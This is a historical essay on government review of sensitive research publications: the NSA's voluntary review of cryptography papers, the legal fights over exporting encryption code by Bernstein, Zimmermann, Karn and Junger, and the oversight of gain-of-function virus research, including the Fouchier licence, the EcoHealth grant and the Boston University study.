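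None of the members had a security clearance for the work, so the NSA's general counsel proposed that they provisionally accept on faith that open cryptography might sometimes endanger the country. They voted 7 to 1 to consider some system of restraint on publication and to decide later whether one was desirable. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some had worked as NSA consultants. By mid-September 1980 the members still had not received the Justice Department's opinion, although it bore directly on their task.

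The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. In January 1981 it approved a two-year trial, which worked as follows:

1. The NSA, after consulting the professional societies, announced which subjects it wanted to see.
2. An author sent a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
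3. The agency returned it promptly, explaining any changes, cuts or delay it wanted as far as secrecy allowed.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.

Authors and journals did not have to take part or comply with the NSA's requests. The committee's verdict did not bind the NSA either.

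Davida alone dissented. He argued that basic research in this field could not be separated from its applications. RSA supports his argument, since its security depends on the difficulty of factoring whole numbers, a very old topic in pure mathematics. He worried that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and thought the public benefits of open research far outweighed the risks to the NSA. The agency, he wrote, should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". An advisory panel to the NSF agreed with much of this in July 1981, calling the scheme unnecessary and likely to damage American research. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the Commerce Department, recommended that the government avoid any use of the arms rules to restrain scientific talks and papers.

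### What the reviewers found

No reliable count of the papers exists. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 and found security problems in two, which it resolved "to the satisfaction of all parties". Landau, writing about two years after the group's recommendation, puts the total at 35 and says "minor changes" were suggested in two. Neither writer identifies the papers or explains the changes, and neither figure covers the later 1980s.

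Even so, an objection rate of around one in twenty is informative. Cryptographers then published fewer than 100 papers a year, so either total is a substantial share of the field. The figures cannot show whether authors kept their most sensitive papers from the NSA. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, encouraged authors to submit papers but never checked whether they had. The American Mathematical Society publicised the NSA's requests without endorsing them.

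The scheme was tolerable mainly because it put so little burden on authors. The NSA read a paper while the journal's referees were reading it, so the review did not have to delay publication, and an author could ignore the result. The reviewers also understood the subject, unlike officials in some other government offices. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and an agency that used the science every day. The gene-splicing committee supervised a much larger field.

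The same features made the scheme weak as a safeguard. The NSA complained that simultaneous review was dangerous because a sensitive manuscript reached a journal before the agency had judged it. Its greatest worry was a "blockbuster", a paper that reported a radical breakthrough and slipped through review. The case of RSA suggests that this worry was justified. The NSA had missed the danger in the grant proposal, and by the time of the symposium *Scientific American* had described RSA to general readers. To keep RSA secret, a review of the finished manuscript would also have had to stop the authors from talking about it.

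A researcher with a major result also has the strongest reasons not to submit it for review. Hellman later admitted that in the heat of the dispute he had followed his ego, believing he would never have a greater effect on society, instead of working out what was right. He still thinks he would have done most of the same things, but he said he was troubled by how he had decided, because the work might have been as harmful as nuclear weapons.

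The procedure Wallerstein describes did not promise immunity to authors who took part, so submitting a paper gave a cautious researcher little legal protection. It depended on goodwill, as Boak told new NSA staff in 1981, because the government had little other leverage. The agency did not always earn that goodwill. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had tampered with the Data Encryption Standard, the official cipher for unclassified government data, to weaken it. Declassified records show that the agency had pressed the cipher's designer, IBM, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two sides compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try.

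In 1984, Pierce was already calling the review system a failure, and he proposed a narrow law on prepublication review to replace the arms rules. The voluntary scheme was designed for a few dozen colleagues and had no obvious way to cope with an industry. It lasted about a decade until, in Inman's words, it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

Inman later concluded that he had overestimated the danger. Foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA lost less intelligence than he had feared. In 2014, after thieves had stolen parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter, he said he would now be more interested in how quickly strong encryption could reach the companies that needed it. The study group had been asked to accept his original estimate without proof, and nobody on the academic side had the clearance to check it.

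## Encryption software and the export rules, 1991 to 2000: one researcher asked, another published

The NSA's voluntary review covered papers, while programs came under the State Department's arms export rules. Until the end of 1996, those rules put all cryptographic systems and software on the US Munitions List, according to *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, a federal judge's ruling on the rules (Patel 1997). Anyone who wanted to send a listed item abroad needed a licence. The government's reason was that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could use encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence.

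The Commerce Department ran a separate, gentler set of export rules for civilian goods. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that fought the encryption rules, reports in its case file *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (2003) that State routinely refused export requests and Commerce routinely approved them. A jurisdiction ruling was therefore useful, because if State decided a program was not a munition, the applicant could deal with Commerce instead.

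### Bernstein's letters

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that the arms rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn any input into a short output from which nobody can practically recover the input. Xerox was giving away one such function. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned any one-way hash function into an encryption system. Two people who shared a key could use it to hold a typed conversation, encrypting each character as they typed it.

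Bernstein's *Commodity Jurisdiction Request for snuffle 5.0 software* (30 June 1992) listed three items for export: a paper describing the method, a source code file for encrypting and another for decrypting. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, before it is translated into instructions a computer can run. The encrypting and decrypting parts of the files were 15 lines each. Bernstein had been giving Snuffle to US citizens inside the country since 1991, and now wanted to post it on sci.crypt, an international online discussion group. He asked the State Department to pass the matter to the Commerce Department and apologised in advance for any procedural mistakes.

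Seven weeks later, Robinson (1992), the director of State's Office of Defense Trade Controls, replied that Snuffle was a "defense article" and needed a licence. He did not mention the paper separately. He added that a commercial product containing Snuffle might fall outside State's control, so the department was prepared to treat a finished product more leniently than 30 lines of code meant for academic discussion.

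Bernstein never applied for a licence, which would have been the next step, according to the *Joint Statement of Undisputed Facts* (1996) that both sides later filed in court. It is hard to see how he could have used one. The New York Times reported in 2000 that under the old rules he needed a separate licence for each person abroad who wanted to read his web page. Bernstein (1993) told Robinson that registering with the department and applying for a licence both "appear to be impossible".

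In March 1993 Bernstein tried to get an answer about the law itself. In a letter that did not name Snuffle, he wrote that he had created "certain information" that he believed was on the Munitions List. He added that it was already published and that published information was exempt from the rules (Bernstein, 1993). He asked eight questions to confirm this and requested a countersigned copy of the letter. A week later he telephoned Charles Ray, an official in Robinson's office. *Excerpts from a State Department conversation* (Bernstein, 1993) records him asking Ray whether a listed item enters the public domain once a library puts it on the shelves.

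After ten weeks Bryant (1993), the head of the office's compliance branch, replied that the office was "unable to advise" on a hypothetical item and that Bernstein should submit the material for another jurisdiction ruling. Bernstein had meanwhile complained to his congressman, Ronald Dellums. Ray (1993), in a letter to Dellums signed by a more senior official, blamed the delay on the complexity of the questions and on Bernstein's refusal to identify the product. Ray's office had been able to tell Bernstein by telephone only that it was illegal to export an item that needed a licence without first getting one.

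The officials had a point, since Bernstein's letter read like a cross-examination and a careful civil servant would hesitate to countersign it. But his main question was whether publishing something at home freed its author to publish it abroad. That did not depend on the product, and the department could have answered it for everyone.

In July 1993 the State Department (1993) replied that Snuffle did not appear to be in the public domain, and that Bernstein, who had written it as a hobby, was apparently a manufacturer of defence articles and should register as one. Later that month he submitted five requests, one each for the paper, the two code files and two sets of instructions in English, so that State would have to consider each alone. In October State issued a single ruling that he needed a licence for all five items. Bernstein's *Commodity Jurisdiction appeal for snuffle 5.0 software*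 (1993) challenged the original 1992 decision on the ground that the hash function provided the secrecy and Snuffle contained no hash function. The State Department later said it could find no record of receiving the appeal.

With help from EFF, Bernstein sued on 21 February 1995. His lawyers asked the judge to seal the exhibits because the arms rules forbade distributing them. On 29 June, nearly three years after his first letter, the State Department wrote that its rules did not cover the paper after all. Bernstein still could not post the code or the English instructions.

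### Zimmermann gives PGP to his friends

Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for their messages. He didn't ask the State Department about it. According to his lawyer, quoted in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*, Zimmermann "gave it to friends" as a political statement about privacy and never intentionally exported it. In June 1991 PGP appeared on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, where people abroad could copy it. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put it there.

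Federal prosecutors in California investigated Zimmermann for two and a half years, according to AP (1996), or three years, according to The Irish Times. On 11 January 1996 they announced that they would not charge anyone over the posting, and declined to explain why. Zimmermann was not punished, but because there was no ruling, programmers with similar software still did not know whether they could legally give it to friends. One critic told AP that the prosecutors wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial while keeping everyone scared.

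Zimmermann came closer than Bernstein to getting what he wanted. By the time the investigation ended, people all over the world were using PGP, while Bernstein still could not post 30 lines of code. But Zimmermann had spent years under threat of prosecution, which Bernstein never faced. Both men had at first given their programs only to people in the United States, and the important difference is that Bernstein asked before going further. After he got his answer in August 1992, he could no longer post Snuffle and plead ignorance. According to Bernstein's *Crypto censorship lives! The real story of export controls* (1993), Ray had told him that a reporter who knowingly let listed data reach foreigners would be breaking the law, regardless of the First Amendment.

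Two people's experiences are weak evidence to base advice on, however. James Demberger, who appears in a footnote to an appeal ruling in Bernstein's case, also posted an encryption program on the internet without a licence, and the State Department found that he had violated the rules. Other people presumably posted programs, heard nothing and left no record.

### Karn's book and Karn's disk

Phil Karn, an engineer in San Diego, asked the State Department about the same code twice. In February 1994 he requested a ruling on *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in its fifth part. Robinson (1994) answered within three weeks that the book was in the public domain and outside the department's control, but that the ruling did not cover the disks of code that readers could order from Schneier.

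Karn then submitted a disk containing the code from the printed pages. In his *Commodity Jurisdiction Request for "Applied Cryptography Source Code Disk"* (1994), he asked for the 15-day review available for mass-market software and argued that the only question left was whether it mattered that the code was on a magnetic disk instead of paper. State took nine weeks, this time also consulting the NSA, and decided that it did. Robinson (1994) explained that the disk was "not an exact representation" of the book, because it put each program in its own file, ready to compile (translate into a form that a computer can run). He considered this "added value" for anyone building encryption into a product.

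Robinson's distinction was real, since typing in thousands of lines of code is tedious and error-prone, but it did little to serve the rule's purpose. A foreign intelligence service could hire a typist, and the disk would have saved the most trouble for hobbyists and small companies.

Karn appealed inside the department and lost in October 1994 and again in June 1995. In March 1996 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected all his arguments. An appeal court sent the case back in 1997 because Commerce had taken over the rules. Commerce also kept the disk under control, basing its decision on 11 of the programs. These included the Vigenère cipher, which dates from the sixteenth century, and a version of Enigma, the German machine cipher that the Allies broke in the Second World War.

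### Is a licence to publish code a prior restraint on speech?

A prior restraint blocks speech or publication before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints violate the First Amendment. Bernstein's lawyers therefore had to show that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme lacked the protections that might make it constitutional.

Justice Department lawyers advised in 1978 that the arms rules extended too far into protected speech, and the department was still warning of this in the early 1980s. A memo to the State Department's legal adviser recommended that State narrow the rules before a court did. Bernstein's lawyers obtained these papers under the Freedom of Information Act and filed them in September 1995, according to EFF.

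In Bernstein's lawsuit, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and in December that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. Three weeks before the December ruling, President Clinton had moved control of civilian encryption exports from State to Commerce. His order told officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it might contain, which was also the government's argument in the lawsuit. Commerce's new rules denied encryption software the exceptions that applied to other software, such as those for published work, fundamental research and programs already available abroad.

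Patel struck down the new rules in August 1997. She postponed most of her order during the government's appeal but left Bernstein free to post Snuffle. On 22 September the appeal court suspended that permission too.

He needed the government's agreement even to teach. In January 1997 the Commerce Department promised not to penalise him for teaching cryptography at the University of Illinois at Chicago that spring, as long as only computers on the university's network could reach the course software. In March the two sides had to amend the agreement to cover a student dormitory's network.

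The Ninth Circuit appeal court upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. In the majority opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), Judge Betty Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. She wrote that requiring mathematicians to get a licence to publish equations would plainly be a prior restraint, even if they could have used words instead.

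The government accepted that cryptographers used code to express ideas. But it argued that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, could also direct a machine without telling the user anything, and that the rules dealt only with this function. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program has compiled it, and that people write source code partly for other people to read. She also argued that if any trace of function removed constitutional protection, the government could license ordinary speech once computers could obey spoken commands.

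Fletcher's first answer is weaker than it looks, because both sides had agreed in their joint statement that compiling takes only the press of a button. Her second is much better, although it leaves open how much function is too much. Snuffle was also an unusually poor example for the government, since it could not encrypt anything until the user added a hash function. PGP or Karn's disk would have been a harder test of the argument. She expressed no opinion on compiled object code.

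She then applied *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under its test, a censor must decide within a short fixed time, the applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a judge, and the censor must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified. Commerce had 90 days to decide on a licence or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. Appeals inside the department had only to finish "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard that Fletcher thought put practically no limit on their discretion.

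That part of the ruling offers guidance for anyone designing a system of advance clearance. The majority objected to a licence with vague grounds, no firm deadline and no review by a judge, but it did not rule out every licence requirement before publication. Fletcher noted that a restraint might also survive if publication would do direct and immediate damage to national security, but that the government had not argued this about Snuffle.

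Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that exchanging source code was mainly conduct and that people too rarely used it to express ideas for Bernstein to challenge the whole scheme. The government asked for a rehearing by a larger panel. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed and withdrew the May opinion, so its ruling that code is speech was binding for less than five months.

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, brought a similar case. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him he needed a licence to export four of his five programs, but could export the printed textbook chapter that contained such code. In 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled against him, holding that programmers write encryption code to perform a task, not to communicate ideas, according to AJR's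 *First Amendment Watch*.

A different appeal court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed that decision on 4 April 2000. Martin (2000), in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The judges held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code, but they gave the government's argument more weight than Fletcher had. They said courts should consider what a program can do when deciding whether the government may restrict it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". Because Commerce had changed the rules again, the judges sent the case back without deciding whether the government had shown this.

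### Notice replaces permission

*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security), let anyone post encryption source code publicly from 14 January 2000 without a review or a licence, provided they sent the bureau the internet address or a copy of the code by the time of posting. Knowingly sending the code directly to any of seven embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained illegal, but posting it publicly where people there might download it did not count. Commercial products still needed a technical review, but a company could export to most customers 30 days after filing a complete request unless it heard otherwise. Sales to foreign governments generally still required a licence, except for widely available retail products.

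Notice was a small burden. In August 2000 KSSL's developers met the requirement for their free encryption software with a short e-mail (*BXA Notification*, 2000). The government gave up the power to refuse but still learned what people were publishing at about the time they published it. In that respect the new rule resembled the NSA's earlier review of papers, except that notice was compulsory.

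Bernstein's lawyer, Cindy Cohn, sent Commerce a list of questions about the rule within days. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) answered them one by one in a reply dated 17 February. It said Bernstein could post his code, did not have to monitor who downloaded it, and could help most foreigners use it. This was the first answer that allowed what he had asked to do, and it came seven years and seven and a half months after his first letter.

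Slow correspondence doesn't explain the wait. State and Commerce usually replied within weeks:

| Request | Days to reply | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein: Snuffle, June 1992 | 51 | Munition; licence needed |
| Bernstein: eight questions, March 1993 | 69 | "Unable to advise" |
| Bernstein: five separate requests, July 1993 | 82 | Licence needed for all five |
| Karn: printed book, February 1994 | 18 | Free to export |
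| Karn: the code on disk, March 1994 | 63 | Munition; licence needed |
| Junger: programs and a book chapter, June 1997 | 22 | Licence needed for four of five programs; printed chapter free |
| Bernstein's lawyer: questions on the new rule, January 2000 | 32 | Free to publish |

A deadline for replies would have helped Bernstein very little. He needed a rule that distinguished publishing an idea from shipping a product, or an official with the authority to make that distinction, and for most of the 1990s he had neither. Karn's quick success with the book shows that asking for a ruling worked well enough when an item plainly fit an exemption.

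Bernstein still thought the new rules too burdensome and renewed his lawsuit in 2002. In July 2003 Patel, who had ruled in his favour three times, dismissed it for lack of standing because he could not show that the rules were harming him. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* lists the government as the winner.

### Why the government changed the rules

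The timing suggests that the lawsuits had some effect. The White House announced the new policy on 16 September 1999, four months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling and while the government was asking for a rehearing. The new rule took effect before the larger panel could hear the case, and on 11 April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel without deciding it. The government had also changed the rules in 1996, shortly before a ruling that it was likely to lose. But that change kept the licences, so litigation alone could evidently lead to new rules that were no looser. No court order forced the government to act in January 2000. The appeal court had suspended Patel's order and withdrawn its own opinion, and Gwin's ruling for the government still stood.

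Commercial pressure explains more of the rule than Bernstein's case does. Most of the rule's text concerns products that companies sell, which the case could not have freed because Fletcher had confined her opinion to source code. Software companies had been lobbying since at least October 1993, when witnesses from two of their trade associations appeared at a congressional hearing (Weitzner 1993, *Notes from House Hearing on Cryptography Export Controls*). Commerce promised American companies "new opportunities" to sell abroad. It also noted their fear that the European Union would let its own firms export encryption freely, and said it would protect them if that happened. IBM, Microsoft, Sun Microsystems, Hewlett-Packard and Citigroup were among those that sent comments.

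The spread of encryption abroad mattered mainly because it strengthened the companies' case. Export controls cost an American firm sales only if foreign customers can buy or copy something comparable elsewhere, and by the late 1990s they could. PGP had been available worldwide for years. In 1997 RSA Data Security, which sold encryption based on the RSA method, joined former intelligence managers and others in telling the Ninth Circuit that the controls harmed national security by encouraging people to write good encryption software outside the United States. When Commerce freed source code in its 2000 rule, it referred to the "open source" approach, in which programmers publish their code for others to use and improve, often across borders, and did not give foreign availability as a reason. It also adopted looser limits on mass-market encryption that the United States had agreed with other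 exporting countries under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a pact on arms and dual-use goods.

Most likely, companies' lost sales drove the general relaxation, while Bernstein and Junger account for much of the special treatment of public source code, which earned no royalties and had few corporate lobbyists behind it. Internal government papers could show whether this is right. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* attributes the January rule to criticism from companies, privacy groups and internet advocates without ranking them. But the government kept loosening the rules after Bernstein's appeal had ended. In October 2000 it dropped the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, which helped companies selling products but did not affect professors posting source code.

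## Gain-of-function experiments on viruses, 2011 to 2026

In 2012, twelve years after the US Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Bernstein's code, the Dutch government applied export rules to a scientific paper. It told Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, that he needed a licence to publish a bird flu experiment in an American journal. Unlike Bernstein, Fouchier soon got a licence, but his employer still went to court over whether he should have needed one.

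Fouchier's experiment was the disputed kind of gain-of-function research. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who had helped draft his country's biosecurity advice, explained in his talk *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) that the term also covers much harmless work, since biologists routinely give microbes new properties.

### The ferret experiment

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but people caught it from birds and rarely passed it to each other. That September, at a conference in Malta, Fouchier announced that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. He told the audience that someone had talked him into doing something "really, really stupid". Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had similar results. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*,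 and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

Four or five years earlier, Fouchier had asked NIH to fund research on whether H5N1 could become airborne. NIH agreed, and the Rotterdam laboratory raised its containment level for the work. He had also sat on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code of conduct of 2007, and he consulted the code when he began. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, van der Bruggen says that nobody ever told Fouchier he had broken a rule. But the early scrutiny dealt with whether the laboratory could do the experiment safely. Apparently nobody settled what would happen if it succeeded and he wanted to publish, and the Dutch government was surprised to learn of the project from the uproar in the United States.

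The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the American government, was the first official body to step in. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals leave out crucial details of both studies. The following month, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed more information from the authors and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had explained, among other things, that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, though many people had assumed they had. If that misunderstanding shaped the December advice, a conversation before the Malta conference might have prevented much of the alarm.

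Neither recommendation was binding, and an American scientist could legally have posted the results on the internet. In the same month as the reversal, the US government published its first general policy on dual-use research in biology, which required funding agencies to look for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins.

### A licence to send a manuscript

Several Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper but found no law that allowed them to. According to van der Bruggen, they saw export control as the only available tool. A 2009 European Union regulation against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons requires a licence to send listed items outside the EU. The list includes highly pathogenic bird flu viruses, and the rules also cover technical information about them.

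The health minister, Edith Schippers, set out the government's position in a letter to parliament on 7 March 2012. The government had already applied it in February, when the World Health Organization gathered flu experts in Geneva, outside the EU, to discuss the two studies. Schippers reported that a colleague had licensed the release of details to a small group there, under strict conditions. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) says the trade secretary, Henk Bleker, reportedly thought the government could keep the "recipe" from the world by refusing a licence to publish.

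Fouchier at first refused to apply. Publishing without a licence could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, so he applied under protest. The licence arrived on 27 April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June. The requirement therefore delayed the paper only briefly, much less than the dispute over the board's advice, which had already held it up for months. If Schippers and Bleker were right about the danger, the requirement also gave the public little protection, because *Science* published the information that had worried them.

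The Erasmus Medical Center objected to the requirement itself and sued when the government rejected its objection. Its case relied mainly on an exemption for basic scientific research, which the EU rules define as work done principally to gain new knowledge and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier said he had wanted to understand how H5N1 could come to spread between mammals. The centre also relied on an exemption for information already in the public domain, because the methods he had used were well known.

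The district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court reasoned that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research, that judges should read exceptions to the regulation strictly, and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

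The court's weakest argument was that the work had a practical goal. Much basic research requires making something before anyone can study it, and Fouchier made the virus to learn what had changed. If any concrete step counts as a practical aim, the exemption for basic research covers little except theory. But Fouchier had weakened his case by saying at other times that the research was meant to help prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Other scientists may easily describe the same project both ways, because funders like to hear about practical benefits while the export rules are looser for work that has none. Van der Bruggen doubted that much purely fundamental research still exists in the life sciences.

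The court had a stronger case for refusing to let scientists decide whether their own work was exempt, since an author who wants to publish has an interest in the answer. But Fouchier said that hundreds of papers a year across the EU dealt with pathogens on the list and would need permits. The list also left out H7N9, he said, a new bird flu strain that had appeared in China that year, infecting 135 people and killing 43 of them. He and other scientists had just announced plans to study it, possibly including experiments that would make it more transmissible. Because H7N9 was not listed, he said, the ruling did not affect those plans.

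In the summer of 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem judgment, on 22 June according to Van der Bruggen's talk and on 15 July according to the article that contains his interview. The judges held that the medical centre had no case because it had applied for and received a licence, so the lower court should never have ruled. They did not say whether the experiment was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence.

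Bernstein could sue because officials had refused him, but Fouchier's employer lost the chance of a ruling because officials had granted its licence. A Dutch scientist who wants a court to decide the principle must now go to court before applying for a licence or after being refused one, and hold back the paper in the meantime. The Erasmus case took about three years. Van der Bruggen said that Dutch scientists and their lawyer still assumed they had to apply, and he doubted that anyone would dare to publish without a licence and see what happened. The Dutch government claimed that the outcome had vindicated its approach.

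Nobody knew how far the duty to obtain an export licence extended either. Formally, a paper in a Dutch journal needed no licence, and presumably Fouchier's announcement in Malta didn't either, since Malta is in the EU. But people anywhere in the world can read a journal's website. Van der Bruggen found it "a bit ridiculous" to carry an export licence to a conference, although the government had issued one for the Geneva meeting.

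In November 2013 the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences advised the government to set up a small permanent board that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. Its members would know about security and politics, which biologists often do not. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. But the academy had wanted advisers who were independent of the government and would consider more than exports.

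### The American pause and the Wuhan grant

By 2014 the debate in the United States had shifted from terrorism to laboratory accidents. That summer federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox and shipped a dangerous flu strain by mistake. In October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible between mammals through the air. It also asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The pause at first affected 21 projects, but NIH later let ten continue, including work to develop the MERS-susceptible mice that drug researchers needed.

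Whether the pause applied to a grant depended on a prediction about experiments that nobody had done yet. One case involved EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how animal viruses reach people. Since 2014 it had held a grant to study bat coronaviruses from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that deals with infections. About $600,000 of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The Wuhan scientists planned to combine the surface proteins of newly discovered bat viruses with the rest of a bat virus called WIV1, to see which of the new viruses might be able to infect people. Virologists call such a combination a chimera.

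In May 2016 NIAID staff read EcoHealth's progress report and told the organization that some of the work appeared to fall under the pause. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied in June that it did not. He argued that WIV1 had never been shown to infect people or make them ill, and that earlier work suggested the chimeras would not be more harmful in animals. He also offered a safeguard in case he was wrong. In July NIAID agreed that the pause did not apply and made the safeguard a condition of the grant. If any chimera grew more than ten times as much as the virus that formed its backbone, the scientists had to stop experimenting with it and send NIAID the data.

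U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how an ad hoc committee of NIH scientists privately discussed whether the project needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions instead of checking further. The group campaigns against this kind of research, but its account rests on official emails obtained from the government.

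Even so, the stop rule was sensible because neither side could know in advance what a chimera would do, and the rule replaced an argument about predictions with a measurement. It was also quick, since EcoHealth had its answer in about six weeks. Its weakness was that the people with the most to lose from a stop had to take, interpret and report the measurement, in a foreign laboratory that NIAID did not inspect.

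Mice with a human version of the protein that SARS-like viruses attach to became sicker from one chimera than from WIV1 itself. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately, as the grant required. EcoHealth answered that it had included the data in its April 2018 progress report and that nobody at NIH had raised a concern. It added that the figures measured the virus's genetic material, not its growth. EcoHealth's next progress report, due in September 2019, reached NIH in August 2021. EcoHealth said it had been locked out of NIH's online system, but NIH investigated and found no evidence of this.

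NIH also said that the viruses in these experiments were genetically much too distant from the one that causes Covid-19 to have turned into it. Whether EcoHealth kept to its conditions is therefore a separate question from how the pandemic began, though the argument over the pandemic's origin is why so many people wanted to know.

In January 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services published an audit which found that EcoHealth had reported late and overseen its partners poorly. It found that NIH had not followed up on the missing report in time and had improperly terminated the grant in April 2020. The auditors also thought NIH had missed chances to control the work better. The department suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in May 2024, and in January 2025 it barred both EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years. It cited the unreported growth,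 the late report and EcoHealth's failure to obtain the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks.

EcoHealth lost its funding for breaking conditions attached to a favourable answer. Nothing in the record suggests that asking would have hurt it if it had then reported promptly and plainly. But a researcher reading about the case could conclude that an official answer creates a written standard that others may later use to judge the work.

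### Boston University does not ask its funder

In October 2022 a team at Boston University posted a study of why the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus caused milder disease than earlier variants. The researchers had made a chimera by giving the original 2020 strain Omicron's spike, the surface protein the virus uses to enter cells. In mice especially vulnerable to Covid-19, the original strain killed all the animals, the chimera killed 80% and Omicron killed none. The team concluded that changes outside the spike accounted for much of Omicron's mildness.

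News stories soon claimed that the university had created a deadlier Covid virus. The university replied that the chimera was less dangerous than the strain it came from, while critics pointed out that it was much deadlier than the variant then in circulation. Both were right, but they used different baselines. The university compared the chimera with its backbone, as EcoHealth's stop rule did. A reviewer worried about accidents would more naturally compare it with Omicron, but would also want to know whether it could evade people's immunity better than the original strain. The mouse results could not show how the chimera would affect people, since the original strain killed all the mice but only a small minority of human patients.

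The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the experiment, but nobody had told NIAID, whose grants the preprint acknowledged. Emily Erbelding, who ran the relevant NIAID division, told the news site STAT that the university's grant applications had not mentioned the work and that the agency would have wanted to discuss it beforehand. The university said that it had paid for the experiment itself, that federal money had gone only to tools and techniques the laboratory also used for other research, and that it had no duty to ask. This was at least a plausible reading of the rules at the time. *Nature* published the study in January 2023.

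The local committees had judged whether the laboratory could contain the virus, and they were probably the right people to do so. They had less reason to consider how the experiment would look to a funder or to a public that had just lived through a pandemic. Calling NIAID would have been easy for the university and might have spared both parties a week of headlines. It might also have set off a federal review that could have taken months, for an experiment that the researchers thought plainly fell outside the rules.

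### Three referrals

That federal review had existed since December 2017, when NIH ended the pause and added extra scrutiny for grants to make viruses more dangerous, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported. The review is usually called P3CO, short for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. If an NIH institute thought a proposal might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, it referred the proposal to a panel at NIH's parent department, which weighed the risks against the benefits.

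By 2021 only three projects had reached the panel. It approved two flu projects in 2018, one of them in Kawaoka's laboratory, but the public learned of this only when *Science* reported it the following year. The number of projects was low largely because of how the procedure worked. It applied only to pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and it exempted work for vaccines and disease surveillance. Review also began only if the institute that wanted to fund a project referred it, and NIH never referred the EcoHealth grant. It may also be that few scientists wanted to do such experiments, or that the prospect of review put them off.

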